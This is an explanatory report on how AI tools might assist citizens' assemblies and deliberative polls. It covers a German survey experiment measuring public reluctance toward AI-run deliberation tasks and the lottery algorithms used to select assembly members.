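# Using AI in citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls: the tasks it can do and which of them people accept

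## How citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls work, and where AI can enter

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, picked by lottery, who meet over several days or weekends to learn about a public question, discuss it and agree on recommendations. A deliberative poll also gathers a random sample of the public to learn and discuss, but participants don't have to agree. Organisers survey them before and after, and report how their opinions changed. Both formats are mini-publics, small groups that resemble the wider population. The lottery, called sortition, usually uses quotas for age, sex, region and similar traits.

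According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988, and organisers have since held more than 150 in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, reports more than 800 mini-publics of all kinds since 1971 in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026). AI is a recent addition, and most current interest is in large language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and can write, summarise, translate and answer questions.

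### From the question to the result

An assembly on youth homelessness in Deschutes County, Oregon, followed the usual order. The non-profit Healthy Democracy launched it in late 2024 with several partners, including DemocracyNext, a think tank that promotes assemblies and publishes a guide to running them.

The process starts with a question on which a commissioner, normally a public authority, wants advice. The commissioner promises to respond to the advice. The wording of the question limits what members can sensibly recommend. In Deschutes, the question was about the county's priorities for community solutions to "prevent and end youth homelessness". An operator at arm's length from the commissioner designs the process, runs the lottery and supplies the facilitators. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* adds a content group that prepares the evidence and an oversight group that settles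 disputes. In a recent case in Vilnius, according to DemocracyNext's *Vilnius Assembly evaluation Executive Summary*, the mayor initiated the assembly, the Vilnius Development Company implemented it and independent experts advised.

Organisers then select members through a two-stage lottery. They first write to between 2,000 and 30,000 households or people chosen at random. A second draw picks members from those who volunteer, so that the group matches the population on the chosen traits. Healthy Democracy, for example, sent letters to 12,500 residents and ended with 30 delegates. The second draw can correct for too few young volunteers or too few without a degree, but not for a trait that nobody measured, such as enjoying meetings. Organisers also have to choose how to set the quotas. For Maine Education 2050's *Maine Citizens' Assembly on Education Priorities* (2026), organisers drew 64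 delegates, four from each of 16 counties, which gives residents of a small county better odds than residents of a populous one.

The members then learn about the issue. The content group writes an information kit and lists speakers who hold different views, and members question these speakers in person. They then split into small groups, usually of six to eight, each with a facilitator who keeps time, shares out turns, draws in quiet members and keeps the group on the question, without steering the outcome. DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* explains that facilitators work from a plan written in advance. Moderation is the narrower job of applying rules on matters such as time limits and abuse, though many writers on deliberative polls also call the facilitator a "moderator". Note-takers record the points made at each table, and staff merge the notes into one account for the whole assembly.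 If members don't share a language, interpreters handle the discussion and translators handle the written material.

Finally, the members draft recommendations and vote on them. The Deschutes delegates met for two weekends and produced 23 recommendations with an approval rate above 77%. The authority should then respond to each recommendation and give its reasons.

Unlike a citizens' assembly, a deliberative poll begins and ends with a survey. Its organisers survey a random sample before inviting the people in it to a weekend of discussion, so they can check how far those who came differ from those who stayed at home. Participants receive balanced briefing materials and talk in small groups. Instead of recommendations, the groups draft questions for a panel of competing experts and politicians. Participants then answer the original survey again. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) add in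 *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* that Fishkin's moderators are trained not to express their own opinions.

The shifts can be large, and they can go in different directions. At a 2007 poll in Sofia on policy towards the Roma, agreement that Roma should live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43% to 21%, while agreement that Roma neighbourhoods breed crime and disease rose from 60% to 69%. Researchers cannot tell from before-and-after figures alone how much of a change came from the discussion and how much from the week's news, so they usually compare participants with a control group who did not deliberate.

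Assemblies and deliberative polls produce different outputs, so different AI tools are useful to them. An assembly has to agree on a text, so software that drafts statements or finds points of agreement directly affects its result. A deliberative poll doesn't need a text, but its many groups come up with questions for a panel to answer. Gelauff and colleagues describe a method that merges similar questions within minutes of the groups finishing.

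### What makes the result legitimate

Members of a mini-public are unelected, so their claim to be heard depends on how they reached their view. Three ideas matter most in the OECD's eleven principles of good practice.

The first is equal voice. Everyone should have an equal chance of being selected, and the facilitator should make sure every participant has an opportunity to speak. Payment and childcare are also part of equal voice, because some people could not accept an invitation without them.

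Second, members should get balanced information. They should see a wide range of accurate evidence and be able to question speakers, including some they choose themselves. The OECD also asks for at least four full days of in-person meetings unless organisers can justify fewer.

The third is giving reasons. The OECD treats a process as deliberative only if participants weigh different options carefully, and its *Deliberative Democracy Toolbox Overview* also requires the public authority to explain to members why it accepts or rejects their recommendations. A vote taken before any discussion would produce a majority, but no reasons that an outsider could examine.

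Several of the principles bear on AI, although the OECD wrote them for human staff. Participants should have the final say over the wording of their recommendations, so software may suggest wording but not decide it. Small-group discussions should be private, so recording them raises the question of who may hear the recordings. The arm's-length rule applies to suppliers too, at least in spirit, because a commissioning authority that configures a tool could use it to influence the discussion.

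### Why organisers look to AI

Cost is the most obvious reason. DemocracyNext gives a range from about $26,000 for a small local assembly in Brazil to several million euros for a national one in France. In the United States, an assembly of five weekends in Petaluma, California, cost $450,000, according to New America's *Dollars for Democracy*. AI can reduce only part of such a bill, namely the cost of facilitation, note-taking, interpreting and analysis. *Frequently asked questions*, by the British participation charity Involve, gives an indicative budget for a local assembly that includes £20,000 to £30,000 for recruiting members, thanking them with a gift and paying their travel, and £7,500 to £15,000 for venue, catering and accessibility. A language model would remove neither of these costs. Meeting online does save on travel and venue, but that saving comes from video calls, and organisers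 can have it with human facilitators. Gelauff and colleagues, who built Stanford's online platform, also acknowledge that they have not been able to reproduce the fellow feeling that grows over coffee and shared meals.

Language is a second pressure. In June 2009, citizens of all 27 countries then in the European Union took part in a deliberative poll held in 21 languages. Few organisers can pay for interpreting on that scale, and the rest must either pick one working language or leave people out.

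Assemblies also produce more discussion than any one person can follow. When 120 people talk in groups of eight, 15 conversations happen at once. The volume grows much further when organisers open the process to the public. In 2024, the Bertelsmann Stiftung foundation combined an assembly of 120 randomly selected citizens with online consultations for Germany's Forum Against Fakes, a process on disinformation. Nearly 424,000 people took part online, submitting more than 3,300 proposals and comments and casting over 1.5 million votes. According to the OECD, a British government consultation with 30,000 responses occupies a team of 25 analysts for three months.

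Behind these practical pressures lies a problem that Fishkin calls the trilemma of democratic reform. Democracies want political equality, in which each person's voice counts the same. They want deliberation, in which people think an issue through. And they want mass participation. Fishkin's claim is that familiar institutions can secure any two of these but lose the third. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, go through the pairs:

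- A national vote combines equality with mass participation but gives little deliberation. One vote among millions is a poor reason to spend evenings studying pensions.
- An open online forum can combine deliberation with wide participation, but the people who turn up are not a fair sample, and organised interests can dominate.
- A mini-public combines equality with deliberation, and leaves almost everyone out.

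The trilemma describes what existing institutions achieve but doesn't prove that others must face the same limits, which is why people hope AI can help. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, describe the present choice as "meaningful deliberation for the few, or superficial participation for the many", and attribute it largely to staffing. Assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members because each additional group needs another trained facilitator and more people to read what it said. If software does this work, adding a participant requires little more than computing time.

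The argument is sound about facilitators, but it doesn't resolve who takes part. Once anyone may join, the random sample that secured equality is lost, and participants will be those with the time and inclination. Inviting very large numbers of people at random would help only if most of them accepted. Gelauff and colleagues discuss "Deliberation Day", which Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 for citizens at large to deliberate just before an election. They think online tools could make something like it affordable, but they expect attendance to remain difficult and want the benefits tested at that scale. AI may well ease the trilemma by making deliberation cheap to provide, but it does much less to change who attends.

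### Twelve tasks, and two other ways of listing them

AI could do many jobs in a deliberation, from checking spelling to chairing the meeting, so researchers have broken the work into tasks. The most useful list for this report is in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (2025), because Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked a representative sample of 1,850 German adults about the tasks on it. On average, respondents were less willing to take part when AI did the work. The short descriptions below, and the matching of tasks to steps, simplify the paper's descriptions.

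| Group | Task | In plain words | Step it touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment and selection | Balanced participation | Choose participants so that the group is mixed and many views get equal weight | Selection |
| | Topic identification | Find subjects worth discussing from trends and recurring concerns | Setting the question |
| Information and argument processing | Content summarisation | Shorten what people have contributed so that others can get an overview | Discussion, reporting back |
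| | Argument highlighting | Point out the most important arguments | Discussion |
| | Argument structuring | Map the arguments and spot where people agree | Discussion, drafting |
| | Opinion aggregation | Combine many individual views or votes into a statement of what the group thinks | Decision |
| Discussion moderation | Fact checking | Check claims and supply accurate, readable information | Briefing, discussion |
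| | Disruption detection | Flag disruptive behaviour and keep the exchange respectful | Discussion |
| | Tone and authenticity | Judge the mood and sincerity of the talk, and check that a range of views is present | Discussion |
| Discussion facilitation | Gamification | Use game-like features, or put chosen arguments forward, to get people to engage with the evidence | Briefing, discussion |
| | Translation | Let people who speak different languages take part together | Every step |
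| | Role-play | Voice a viewpoint so that participants have to deal with opposing arguments | Discussion |

The original descriptions present each task as if it succeeds, for instance by stating that aggregation reflects collective decisions "effectively and transparently". They also don't explain how the tool works, which matters because Jungherr and Rauchfleisch themselves distinguish between analytic and generative tools. Analytic tools sort, rank or group what people said, while generative tools write new text, such as a summary or a translation. Most of the twelve tasks allow either. For example, a program can sum up a debate by picking out six typical comments or by composing a paragraph that no participant wrote. If an analytic tool hides a comment or puts it in the wrong category, anyone with access to the originals can see the error. A generative tool may attribute to the group,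 in fluent prose, a view that nobody held. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that the two kinds of tool may affect people's sense of autonomy and authenticity differently, but their survey cannot test this.

The researcher Sammy McKinney, whose work the OECD draws on, listed eleven uses of AI in citizens' assemblies alone. Like the twelve, they include translation, facilitation, grouping opinions and finding agreement, and McKinney's devil's advocate is close to role-play. The new uses come mostly at the beginning and end of the process: simplifying the briefing papers, helping members think up questions for experts, answering members' own questions, and explaining the outcome to the public. McKinney also includes scoring the quality of a discussion as it happens, but not choosing the participants.

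It is also not among the OECD's nine types, which are information development (drafting and adapting material), sense-making (sorting large amounts of text), translation, transcription, virtual assistance (chatbots), moderation, facilitation, simulation (scenarios and pictures of, for example, a redesigned street) and participation architecture (the design of whole platforms). Sense-making covers most of what Jungherr and Rauchfleisch divide into summarising, highlighting, structuring and aggregating. Transcription is on neither of the other two lists, although software cannot summarise a spoken discussion until it has been transcribed.

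### What is already in use

The OECD based its types partly on 50 real cases in 22 countries, which its staff found through desk research and published in June 2026. Sense-making, virtual assistance and translation were the most common uses. The OECD warns that the findings do not generalise to all uses of AI in participation. The cases cover citizen participation in general, including public consultations and city websites, which probably explains why chatbots rank so high. Bogotá's Chatico, for example, guides residents around the city's participation platform over WhatsApp, but 30 delegates with staff in the room would rarely need such help. The number of cases also doesn't measure how well the tools worked. The OECD found that most adoption was ad hoc or in pilots, and that local governments led it.

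Among mini-publics proper, the OECD sees the most active experimentation in live facilitation and larger-scale deliberation. Its examples cover nearly every stage. In Chile in 2021, 514 people deliberated online for three days with an automated facilitator that allocated speaking time. The facilitators of a Belgian citizens' panel in 2023 recorded the discussions and used software to transcribe them. Austria's 2022 climate assembly put its draft recommendations to about 6,000 members of the public through Polis, a tool that groups people by how they vote on one another's statements. After France's convention on the end of life, the body that had hosted it adopted a tool that lets anyone query the videos and written records. In Deschutes County, the facilitators used a platform from the non-profit Cortico that combined transcription, sense-making and drafting, both during and after the sessions.

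## Which tasks people say they would accept

The fullest evidence on this question comes from the German survey experiment behind the list of twelve tasks. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch wanted to measure how people react when they are invited to take part. Much of the earlier research studied people who were required to participate or had an incentive to, so it missed those who would have declined on learning that AI was involved.

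### How the German experiment worked

The polling company Ipsos ran the survey online from 11 to 18 February 2025, with quotas for age, gender, region and education so that the sample resembled Germany's adult population. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch removed 97 people who had failed at least two of three attention checks, leaving 1,850. They had preregistered the study by filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result.

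Each respondent read short descriptions of six tasks, drawn at random from the twelve. Three of the descriptions, also chosen at random, named AI as doing the work, and the other three named humans. For summarising, the two versions differed only in whether "AI tools" or "human moderators" can "summarize contributions and information to help participants gain an overview". Two tasks needed slightly more rewording. For one, respondents read about either AI translation tools or human translators. For the other, they read about either AI agents that simulate other perspectives or human moderators who provide them. Because the versions were assigned at random, any consistent difference in the answers comes from naming AI rather than humans.

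After each description, respondents imagined having the chance to join such a session and answered the question "how interested do you think you would be in doing so?" The scale ran from 1 (not at all interested) to 7 (extremely interested). They then rated their agreement with five statements, also from 1 to 7:

- This makes it hard for people like me to be heard.
- It makes it easy to find the best policy.
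- It ensures a fair discussion and policy process.
- I trust the process.
- It leaves room for diverse views.

The researchers reversed the scores for the first statement and averaged all five into an index of expected quality. Each of the 1,850 people responded to six descriptions, giving 11,100 answers on each measure.

Respondents never saw an AI tool in use. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch consider this a strength, since most people who receive an invitation will know just as little about the tool. That is a good argument if the aim is to learn who would accept an invitation, but people may feel differently after using the tool for a day.

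### The size of the AI penalty

People were less willing to take part, and expected lower quality, when the description named AI instead of humans. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this difference the AI penalty. The share of answers expressing willingness to take part fell from 47.4% to 40.0%, and the share rating expected quality above the midpoint of the scale fell from 56.9% to 47.5%.

Interest was 0.30 scale points lower with AI (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.34), and expected quality was 0.29 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.32). According to the study's preprint, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had preregistered only the question of whether people would react differently to AI, without predicting the direction. The lack of a prediction hardly matters because the intervals are so far from zero.

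A drop of 0.30 points is modest compared with how much people's answers varied. The standard deviation of the interest answers, a measure of their spread around the average, was 1.98 points, more than six times the drop. Interest in politics can matter as much as who does the work. Two people three points apart on the seven-point scale for political interest differed by almost 0.4 points in their interest in a session, whoever ran it. Even when humans did the work, more than half of the answers did not express willingness to take part.

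Organisers would still notice a fall from 47.4% to 40.0%. They would lose nearly one in six of the people who would otherwise have been willing, and recruiting a mixed group is already difficult.

At the end of the survey, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked people who had shown no interest (a score of 1 or 2) in at least one AI-run session to explain why in their own words. This group had 761 people, or 41% of the sample. An OpenAI language model sorted their replies into categories. Of the group, 45% cited distrust or fear of AI, and another 13% said they preferred dealing with people.

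Jungherr and Rauchfleisch conclude that the penalty is due mainly to fundamental concerns about whether AI is trustworthy and desirable as a partner in deliberation. The replies fit that explanation but don't establish it. The researchers did not report why people turned down human-run sessions, so the two sets of reasons can't be compared. Some of the 761 would probably have refused any session, and their reasons for avoiding AI may have had little effect on the outcome. The 45% is also about 340 people, fewer than one in five of the whole sample.

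### Who penalises AI most

The penalty varied greatly with people's views of AI. Respondents rated its benefits and risks in five areas: the economy, defence, government planning, election campaigns and threats to humanity. They reported how often they used AI and whether they thought it could develop a sense of humour, a personality, consciousness or morals. They also answered separate questions about technology in daily life, such as whether it saves time or causes stress.

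The table shows how the gap between AI and human versions changed with each extra point on these seven-point scales. A plus sign means a smaller penalty, and a minus sign means a larger one.

| One point higher on | Change in the gap for interest | Change in the gap for expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of AI | +0.07 | +0.10 |
| Risks of AI | −0.13 | −0.14 |
| Belief that AI can develop human traits | +0.10 | +0.12 |
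| Use of AI | +0.03 | No clear change |
| Benefits of technology in daily life | No clear change | No clear change |
| Risks of technology in daily life | No clear change | No clear change |

Consider two people who have average views except about the risks of AI. The model estimates that when AI does the work, interest drops by about 0.46 points for the person who is a standard deviation more worried than average, and by about 0.13 points for the person who is a standard deviation less worried. These changes add up, so if the less worried person is also a standard deviation above average in both seeing benefits from AI and crediting it with human traits, the model estimates a slight preference for AI.

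People who saw more benefits in everyday technology were more interested in taking part overall, but the use of AI put them off as much as it did everyone else. Organisers therefore cannot assume that people comfortable with smartphones and video calls will also be comfortable with an AI facilitator.

Using AI often was only weakly related to the penalty. Frequent users showed a slightly smaller drop in interest, but their expectations of quality fell just as much as other people's. The belief that AI can develop human traits was more strongly related to the penalty. The survey offers no evidence that making a tool seem more human, for example with a name and a friendly voice, would reduce the penalty, because the researchers measured people's existing beliefs and did not try to change them.

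Jungherr and Rauchfleisch describe the result as a new "deliberative divide" between people who are comfortable with AI and people who are not. They argue that it cuts across familiar gaps in participation, such as those by education. Their evidence for the divide is good, but the claim that it cuts across other gaps goes further than their analysis.

Younger people were more interested in the sessions than older people, by about 0.08 points per decade of age. An age gap of 40 years therefore corresponded to about as large a difference in interest as the AI penalty. Education and income had no clear relationship with interest. These results combine both kinds of session, and the full results in the preprint include no test of whether the AI penalty was larger for older people or for those with less education.

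Such a gap could still exist. If people with less education tend to see more risk in AI, sessions that use AI will lose more of them, even though the statistical model counts the loss as an effect of their attitudes. Researchers could check by comparing the penalty across age and education groups without adjusting for views of AI.

Attitudes may also have shifted since early 2025, when the average respondent rated AI's risks 4.6 out of 7 and its benefits 3.8, and rarely used AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch say the penalty could grow if people lose jobs to AI, or shrink if they see their lives improve. It could also fade as AI becomes ordinary. They also caution that people in other countries may react differently from Germans.

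### Results for individual tasks

Results varied around the average from task to task. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch chart all twelve tasks but report results for only five in their text. Respondents rated AI lower than humans for summarising content, highlighting arguments, structuring arguments and aggregating opinions, and about the same for fact checking.

The seven remaining tasks are choosing a balanced group, finding topics, detecting disruption, judging tone and authenticity, gamification, translation and role-play. The text does not identify which of these showed a significant difference, and the supplement to the preprint gives detailed results for the averages but not for individual tasks. The written findings are therefore not evidence that Germans accept AI translation or object to AI role-play.

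At least some of these seven tasks probably carried a penalty too. Each of the twelve tasks received almost the same number of answers, so the gaps in interest must average about 0.30 points. If there were no gap for fact checking or any of the seven, the four tasks that respondents marked down would need an average gap of almost 0.9 points, three times the overall penalty, which is hard to believe.

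The four tasks with a reported penalty all belong to the same group, information and argument processing. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that researchers and practitioners tend to have the highest hopes for AI in these tasks. They found the result for fact checking surprising because they considered AI less suited to establishing facts than to mapping arguments.

People may have penalised the four tasks because they all involve what participants have said. A summary can leave out someone's point, and a map of the arguments can put it in the wrong place. Fact checking deals with claims about the world, which people can compare with outside evidence. The wording of the fact-checking description fits this explanation, because it also mentioned summarising, but of "material" rather than participants' contributions. If people disliked all AI summaries, they should have penalised this task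 as well.

Researchers at Penn State in the United States also found that people trust AI and human fact-checkers about equally. They showed 291 people headlines in simulated social media posts, some labelled as checked by AI and others as checked by humans. Participants trusted the two for different reasons, and tended to trust AI more for scanning large amounts of material. This is only weak support for the German result, because reading headlines alone is very different from hearing a machine correct a neighbour in a discussion.

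### How much weight the ranking can bear

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not design the study behind the chart to rank tasks by acceptability. They describe the comparison of individual tasks as exploratory, and they did not include it in their preregistered plan. The number of answers per task is also fairly small for such a comparison.

For any one task, about 462 people read the AI version and a different group of about 462 read the human version. Even if the two groups had identical views on average, their scores would differ a little by chance. The typical size of this chance difference, called the standard error, depends on the spread of the answers and the size of the groups:

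1.98 × √(2 ÷ 462) ≈ 0.13 points

A difference is usually considered statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error. For interest in taking part, that threshold is about 0.26 points, and the average penalty of 0.30 points is only just above it.

If people disliked AI equally for every task, with a true penalty of 0.30 points, chance would still push the measured gap below 0.26 in about 37% of cases. Four or five of the twelve tasks would then seem to carry no clear penalty. The measured gaps would typically range from about 0.1 to 0.5 points, which could easily look like a meaningful ranking of the tasks.

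The table shows the chance of detecting a gap of a given size for one task, before any correction for running many tests.

| True gap between AI and humans | Chance of a significant result for interest | Chance of a significant result for expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 points | 12% | 22% |
| 0.20 points | 34% | 65% |
| 0.30 points | 63% | 94% |
| 0.40 points | 87% | More than 99% |

Expected quality is the more informative measure because the answers vary less. Their standard deviation is 1.29, so a gap of about 0.17 points is statistically significant. If every task had the average quality penalty of 0.29, each task would have about a 7% chance of showing a gap too small to be significant, and there would be around a 60% chance that at least one of the twelve did. A single exception such as fact checking could therefore be due to chance on this measure too.

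Jungherr and Rauchfleisch corrected for running many tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the share of false positives among significant results. It sets a stricter threshold for significance, which makes real differences easier to miss. If all twelve tasks had the same penalty of 0.30 for interest, nearly half of those penalties would not be significant after the correction.

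Comparing two tasks with each other is harder still, because both gaps contain chance error. For interest, the two gaps must differ by about 0.36 points to be significantly different, which is more than the average penalty. Suppose the measured gap was 0.40 for summarising and 0.10 for fact checking. Only the first would be significant, but the 0.30-point difference between them could be due to chance. A reader who saw only which tasks were significant would probably conclude that people treat the two differently.

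The case that people are warier of AI for information and argument processing is stronger if the four tasks are combined, which gives about 1,850 answers for each version. Comparing these four tasks directly with the other eight could detect a difference in the interest penalty of about 0.16 points. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch say people were "especially hesitant" about this group, but they base this on the chart of individual tasks, which is weaker evidence.

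A different analysis of the same data could also narrow the margins of error for individual tasks. The estimate of the average penalty is precise partly because each respondent rated both AI and human versions of various tasks, so the researchers could account for how keen that person was in general. The tests for individual tasks simply compared two groups of people. Using each person's five other answers as a baseline would remove much of the variation between people.

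An average penalty is well supported so far, at least among Germans in early 2025, but the evidence that it differs between tasks is only suggestive. A task's position on the chart is therefore not a good reason for an organiser to choose AI for that task over another.

### Interest in a session and approval of a task

Even a precise ranking would not show directly which uses of AI people approve of, because the first question was about interest in joining a session. Someone may think AI translation is an excellent idea and still not want to spend a weekend discussing pensions. Another person may dislike the idea of AI summaries but come anyway because they care about the topic. Random assignment spreads such people evenly across both groups, so the comparison between AI and humans is fair. But the 40.0% who were willing to join AI-run sessions are not the share of Germans who accept AI in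 deliberation, and the rest did not necessarily reject it.

The index of expected quality comes closer to measuring approval because it includes fairness and trust, but it still records what people expect from the process as a whole. A respondent could expect poor results from AI facilitation and still not object to an organiser trying it. Nobody asked respondents whether organisers should be allowed to use AI for the task, or under what conditions.

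The experiment also offered a starker choice between AI and humans than organisers usually face. Its descriptions did not include a facilitator who uses AI to take notes, or a human translator who corrects a machine's draft. In Deschutes County, for example, human facilitators led the discussions and used software to help with transcription and analysis. People might penalise such a combination less than a session in which AI seems to replace the person, but the experiment did not test this.

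Without AI, some tasks, such as interpreting between many languages, would often not get done. A participant who would prefer a human interpreter might still choose a machine over sitting through a discussion in a language they don't understand. The German survey compared AI only with human translators, so its results do not cover the choice between AI and no interpreting at all.

Each respondent also rated several tasks, but always as separate sessions, whereas a real assembly might use AI for transcription, summaries and fact checking on the same day. The data therefore cannot show whether the penalties would add up or whether people would object equally to AI however many tasks it performs.

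The penalty appeared even though the descriptions presented every task as a success, whether AI or people did it. A more realistic account would mention errors by both AI and human moderators, and it isn't clear which would lose more support.

### What other surveys add

Few other surveys ask about separate AI tasks in public decision-making. The closest is the ninth round of Global Dialogues by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that collects public views on AI. It had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, recruited through Prolific, an online service that supplies people for research studies. The organisation stresses that the poll was not nationally representative. Participants were more urban and more active online than the general population, and two thirds were under 35.

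Support for AI depended heavily on how much authority it would have. When asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, 49.7% of respondents chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide for themselves. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide on their behalf, and only 8.4% wanted another person to do so.

In the Global Dialogue, about 31% of respondents would be comfortable with an AI generating their arguments and about 27% with an AI representing those arguments, but fewer than 10% would let it attend a meeting in their place. In these uses the AI would speak for the respondent, whereas in the German survey's role-play it would present opposing views for participants to answer.

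The question about finding common ground helps most in interpreting the German results. Thirty-eight per cent of participants said AI should be used for this "whenever it might be useful", but only 13.5% would base new policies or rules on the common ground it identified. The German description of opinion aggregation combined these two ideas, since AI would gather people's preferences in order to "reflect collective decisions". Some respondents may have been happy for software to count and compare views but uneasy about it announcing what the group had decided. A survey would have to ask about these separately to find out.

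Believing that AI is competent did not make people willing to give it authority. More than a third of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. Improving a tool's accuracy may therefore do little to persuade people to let it make the decision.

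The same survey seems to contradict the AI penalty in one respect. Participants chose AI help with decisions more often than human help in all four areas for which the Collective Intelligence Project reports figures. For local services, 46.7% chose AI and 35.8% chose humans, and for spending local taxes or resources, 47.8% chose AI and 28.0% chose humans. AI led by about 18 points or more in the other two areas, everyday administrative decisions and rules for online content.

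Several differences between the surveys could explain this. The Global Dialogue participants were younger than the German sample and came from many countries. They were also asked about help with making up their own minds, while the Germans were asked who should run part of a group discussion. A person might ask a chatbot to explain a council budget and still want a human to summarise what the neighbours said about it. Only a survey that puts both questions to the same people could show how much of the contrast comes from the task and how much from the sample.

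In the Global Dialogue, 77.2% said that a personalised AI report on what a community decision would mean for their household would make them more likely to take part in it. Among them, a widely shared reason was that they needed information before they could make a reasonable decision. The appeal may therefore lie mostly in the report, whoever writes it, but there was no comparison with the same report from a council employee. The German experiment, with its matching human descriptions, was designed to separate the effect of the service from the effect of having AI provide it.

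The British innovation charity Nesta instead asked people to assess two particular tools in depth. In 2025, it ran 36 workshops with 281 members of the public and users of social care services. One tool was Consult, which the British government's AI incubator developed to analyse responses to public consultations. This work is similar to summarising and aggregating, two of the tasks for which German respondents gave AI lower ratings.

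Participants watched videos about the tools, discussed them with experts and weighed the benefits and risks. Nesta then produced a label for each tool showing how confident the public was in it and which safeguards they recommended. The developers of both tools accepted all the recommendations. Unlike a score from 1 to 7, this process can record that people would accept a tool on certain conditions, such as staff checking its work. But the second tool, Magic Notes, reduces paperwork for social workers, so comparing the two labels would reveal little about which assembly tasks people would rather leave to humans.

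## Choosing participants and topics

One of the twelve task descriptions in the German survey was "AI tools select participants for online discussions". Software already draws the members of many citizens' assemblies, but it works quite differently from what most people would imagine from that description.

### How the lottery works

The second draw picks the panel from the volunteers who accepted a random invitation. In Germany, municipalities hold the address registers, so organisers have to choose municipalities before they can choose whom to invite. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) compares ways of choosing the municipalities, using data from Germany's national assembly on nutrition.

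Typically only 2% to 5% of people accept the invitation, according to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021). Some groups, such as graduates, accept more often than others, and the quotas in the second draw correct for this. The quotas are usually ranges, so a panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women.

Organisers who use quotas almost always have to give volunteers unequal chances of being selected. Suppose ten people volunteer, seven with degrees and three without, and the panel needs two of each. The graduates' chances then average 2/7, or 29%, while the others' average 2/3, or 67%.

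The quotas don't determine which two of the seven graduates get seats. A program that always picked the same two would meet the quotas but give the other five no chance. Older programs had a milder form of this problem. They added one person at a time, choosing at random among those who seemed unlikely to make the quotas hard to meet later. Flanigan and colleagues tested one such program, which they call LEGACY, on ten real pools. In nine, it gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. These tended to be people with several traits common in the pool.

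Their own method, LEXIMIN, is a lottery over whole panels. A panel is valid if it has the right size and meets every quota. The program gives each valid panel a probability, possibly zero, and then draws one. A volunteer's chance of selection is the total probability of all the panels that include them. LEXIMIN sets the probabilities so that the lowest individual chance is as high as possible:

maximise minᵢ πᵢ, where πᵢ = Σ p(P) over all valid panels P that include person i

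Here p(P) is the probability of panel P, and πᵢ is person i's chance of selection. The program raises the lowest chance as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

In the example, there are 21 possible pairs of graduates and 3 possible pairs of non-graduates, which makes 63 valid panels. If all the panels are equally likely, each graduate is on 18 of them and has a 2/7 chance of being chosen, while each non-graduate is on 42 and has a 2/3 chance. No lottery could raise the lowest chance above 2/7, because the seven graduates fill two seats and their chances must therefore add up to 2.

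Real pools have far too many valid panels to list, so LEXIMIN starts with a few and finds the fairest lottery over those. It then searches for the valid panel that would improve fairness most, adds it and recalculates. When no further panel would help, the lottery is provably the fairest possible. For the largest pool in the study, with 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, this took 67 minutes on a laptop. Volunteers' average chance of selection was 6.4%, and the lowest was 2.6%, compared with at most 0.03% under LEGACY. By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assembly members, had used LEXIMIN for more than 40 panels.

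### Optimisation and the survey question

LEXIMIN solves a mathematical problem that people have fully specified. Organisers choose the traits and quotas, and the researchers chose the definition of fairness. Unlike a language model, the program does not learn from examples, so it cannot pick up prejudices from past assemblies. It also does not assess whether a volunteer is articulate or reasonable. If the result is unfair, an auditor can look for the cause in the quotas, the pool or the definition of fairness.

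This makes the survey item hard to interpret. It described AI tools "ensuring demographic diversity and balancing power dynamics" so that many views are heard. A respondent could easily have imagined a program that reads people's profiles and decides who deserves a seat. The human version was no closer to normal practice, since it had "human moderators" selecting participants, which would defeat the purpose of a lottery.

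The answers therefore don't show whether people would accept a lottery that a computer runs. They wouldn't justify giving up sortition software if the score were low, or letting a language model vet volunteers if it were high. Organisers who use LEXIMIN and announce that "AI selects the participants" may put people off needlessly. "A computer draws the panel by lottery, using quotas that we have published" is more accurate and gives people the information they would need to object.

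### Checking the draw

Volunteers cannot see a computer's random draw, so they have to trust the organisers. In *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia propose that observers should be able to understand each person's chance of being chosen without knowing much about probability, and to verify that the actual draw uses those chances.

In 2020, organisers in Michigan converted LEXIMIN's output into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and drew the three digits of the winning number from lottery machines. Each volunteer could look up how many of the panels they were on, so someone on 60 of them would know that their chance of selection was 6%. In tests on 11 real pools, converting the output into such a list changed people's chances very little. Spectators still have to trust that the organisers recorded everyone's traits correctly and set reasonable quotas.

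The calculation that produces the list remains hard to explain. The Sortition Foundation suggests that it may be worth giving up a little mathematical fairness for a method that the public can understand more easily. *Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) offers such a method, which gives every valid panel the same probability. The effect is the same as drawing names from a hat and starting again until a draw meets all the quotas. The paper's program, MAXENTROPY, is much faster than repeated drawing, and it produced a panel for 78 of 86 real pools within 20 minutes.

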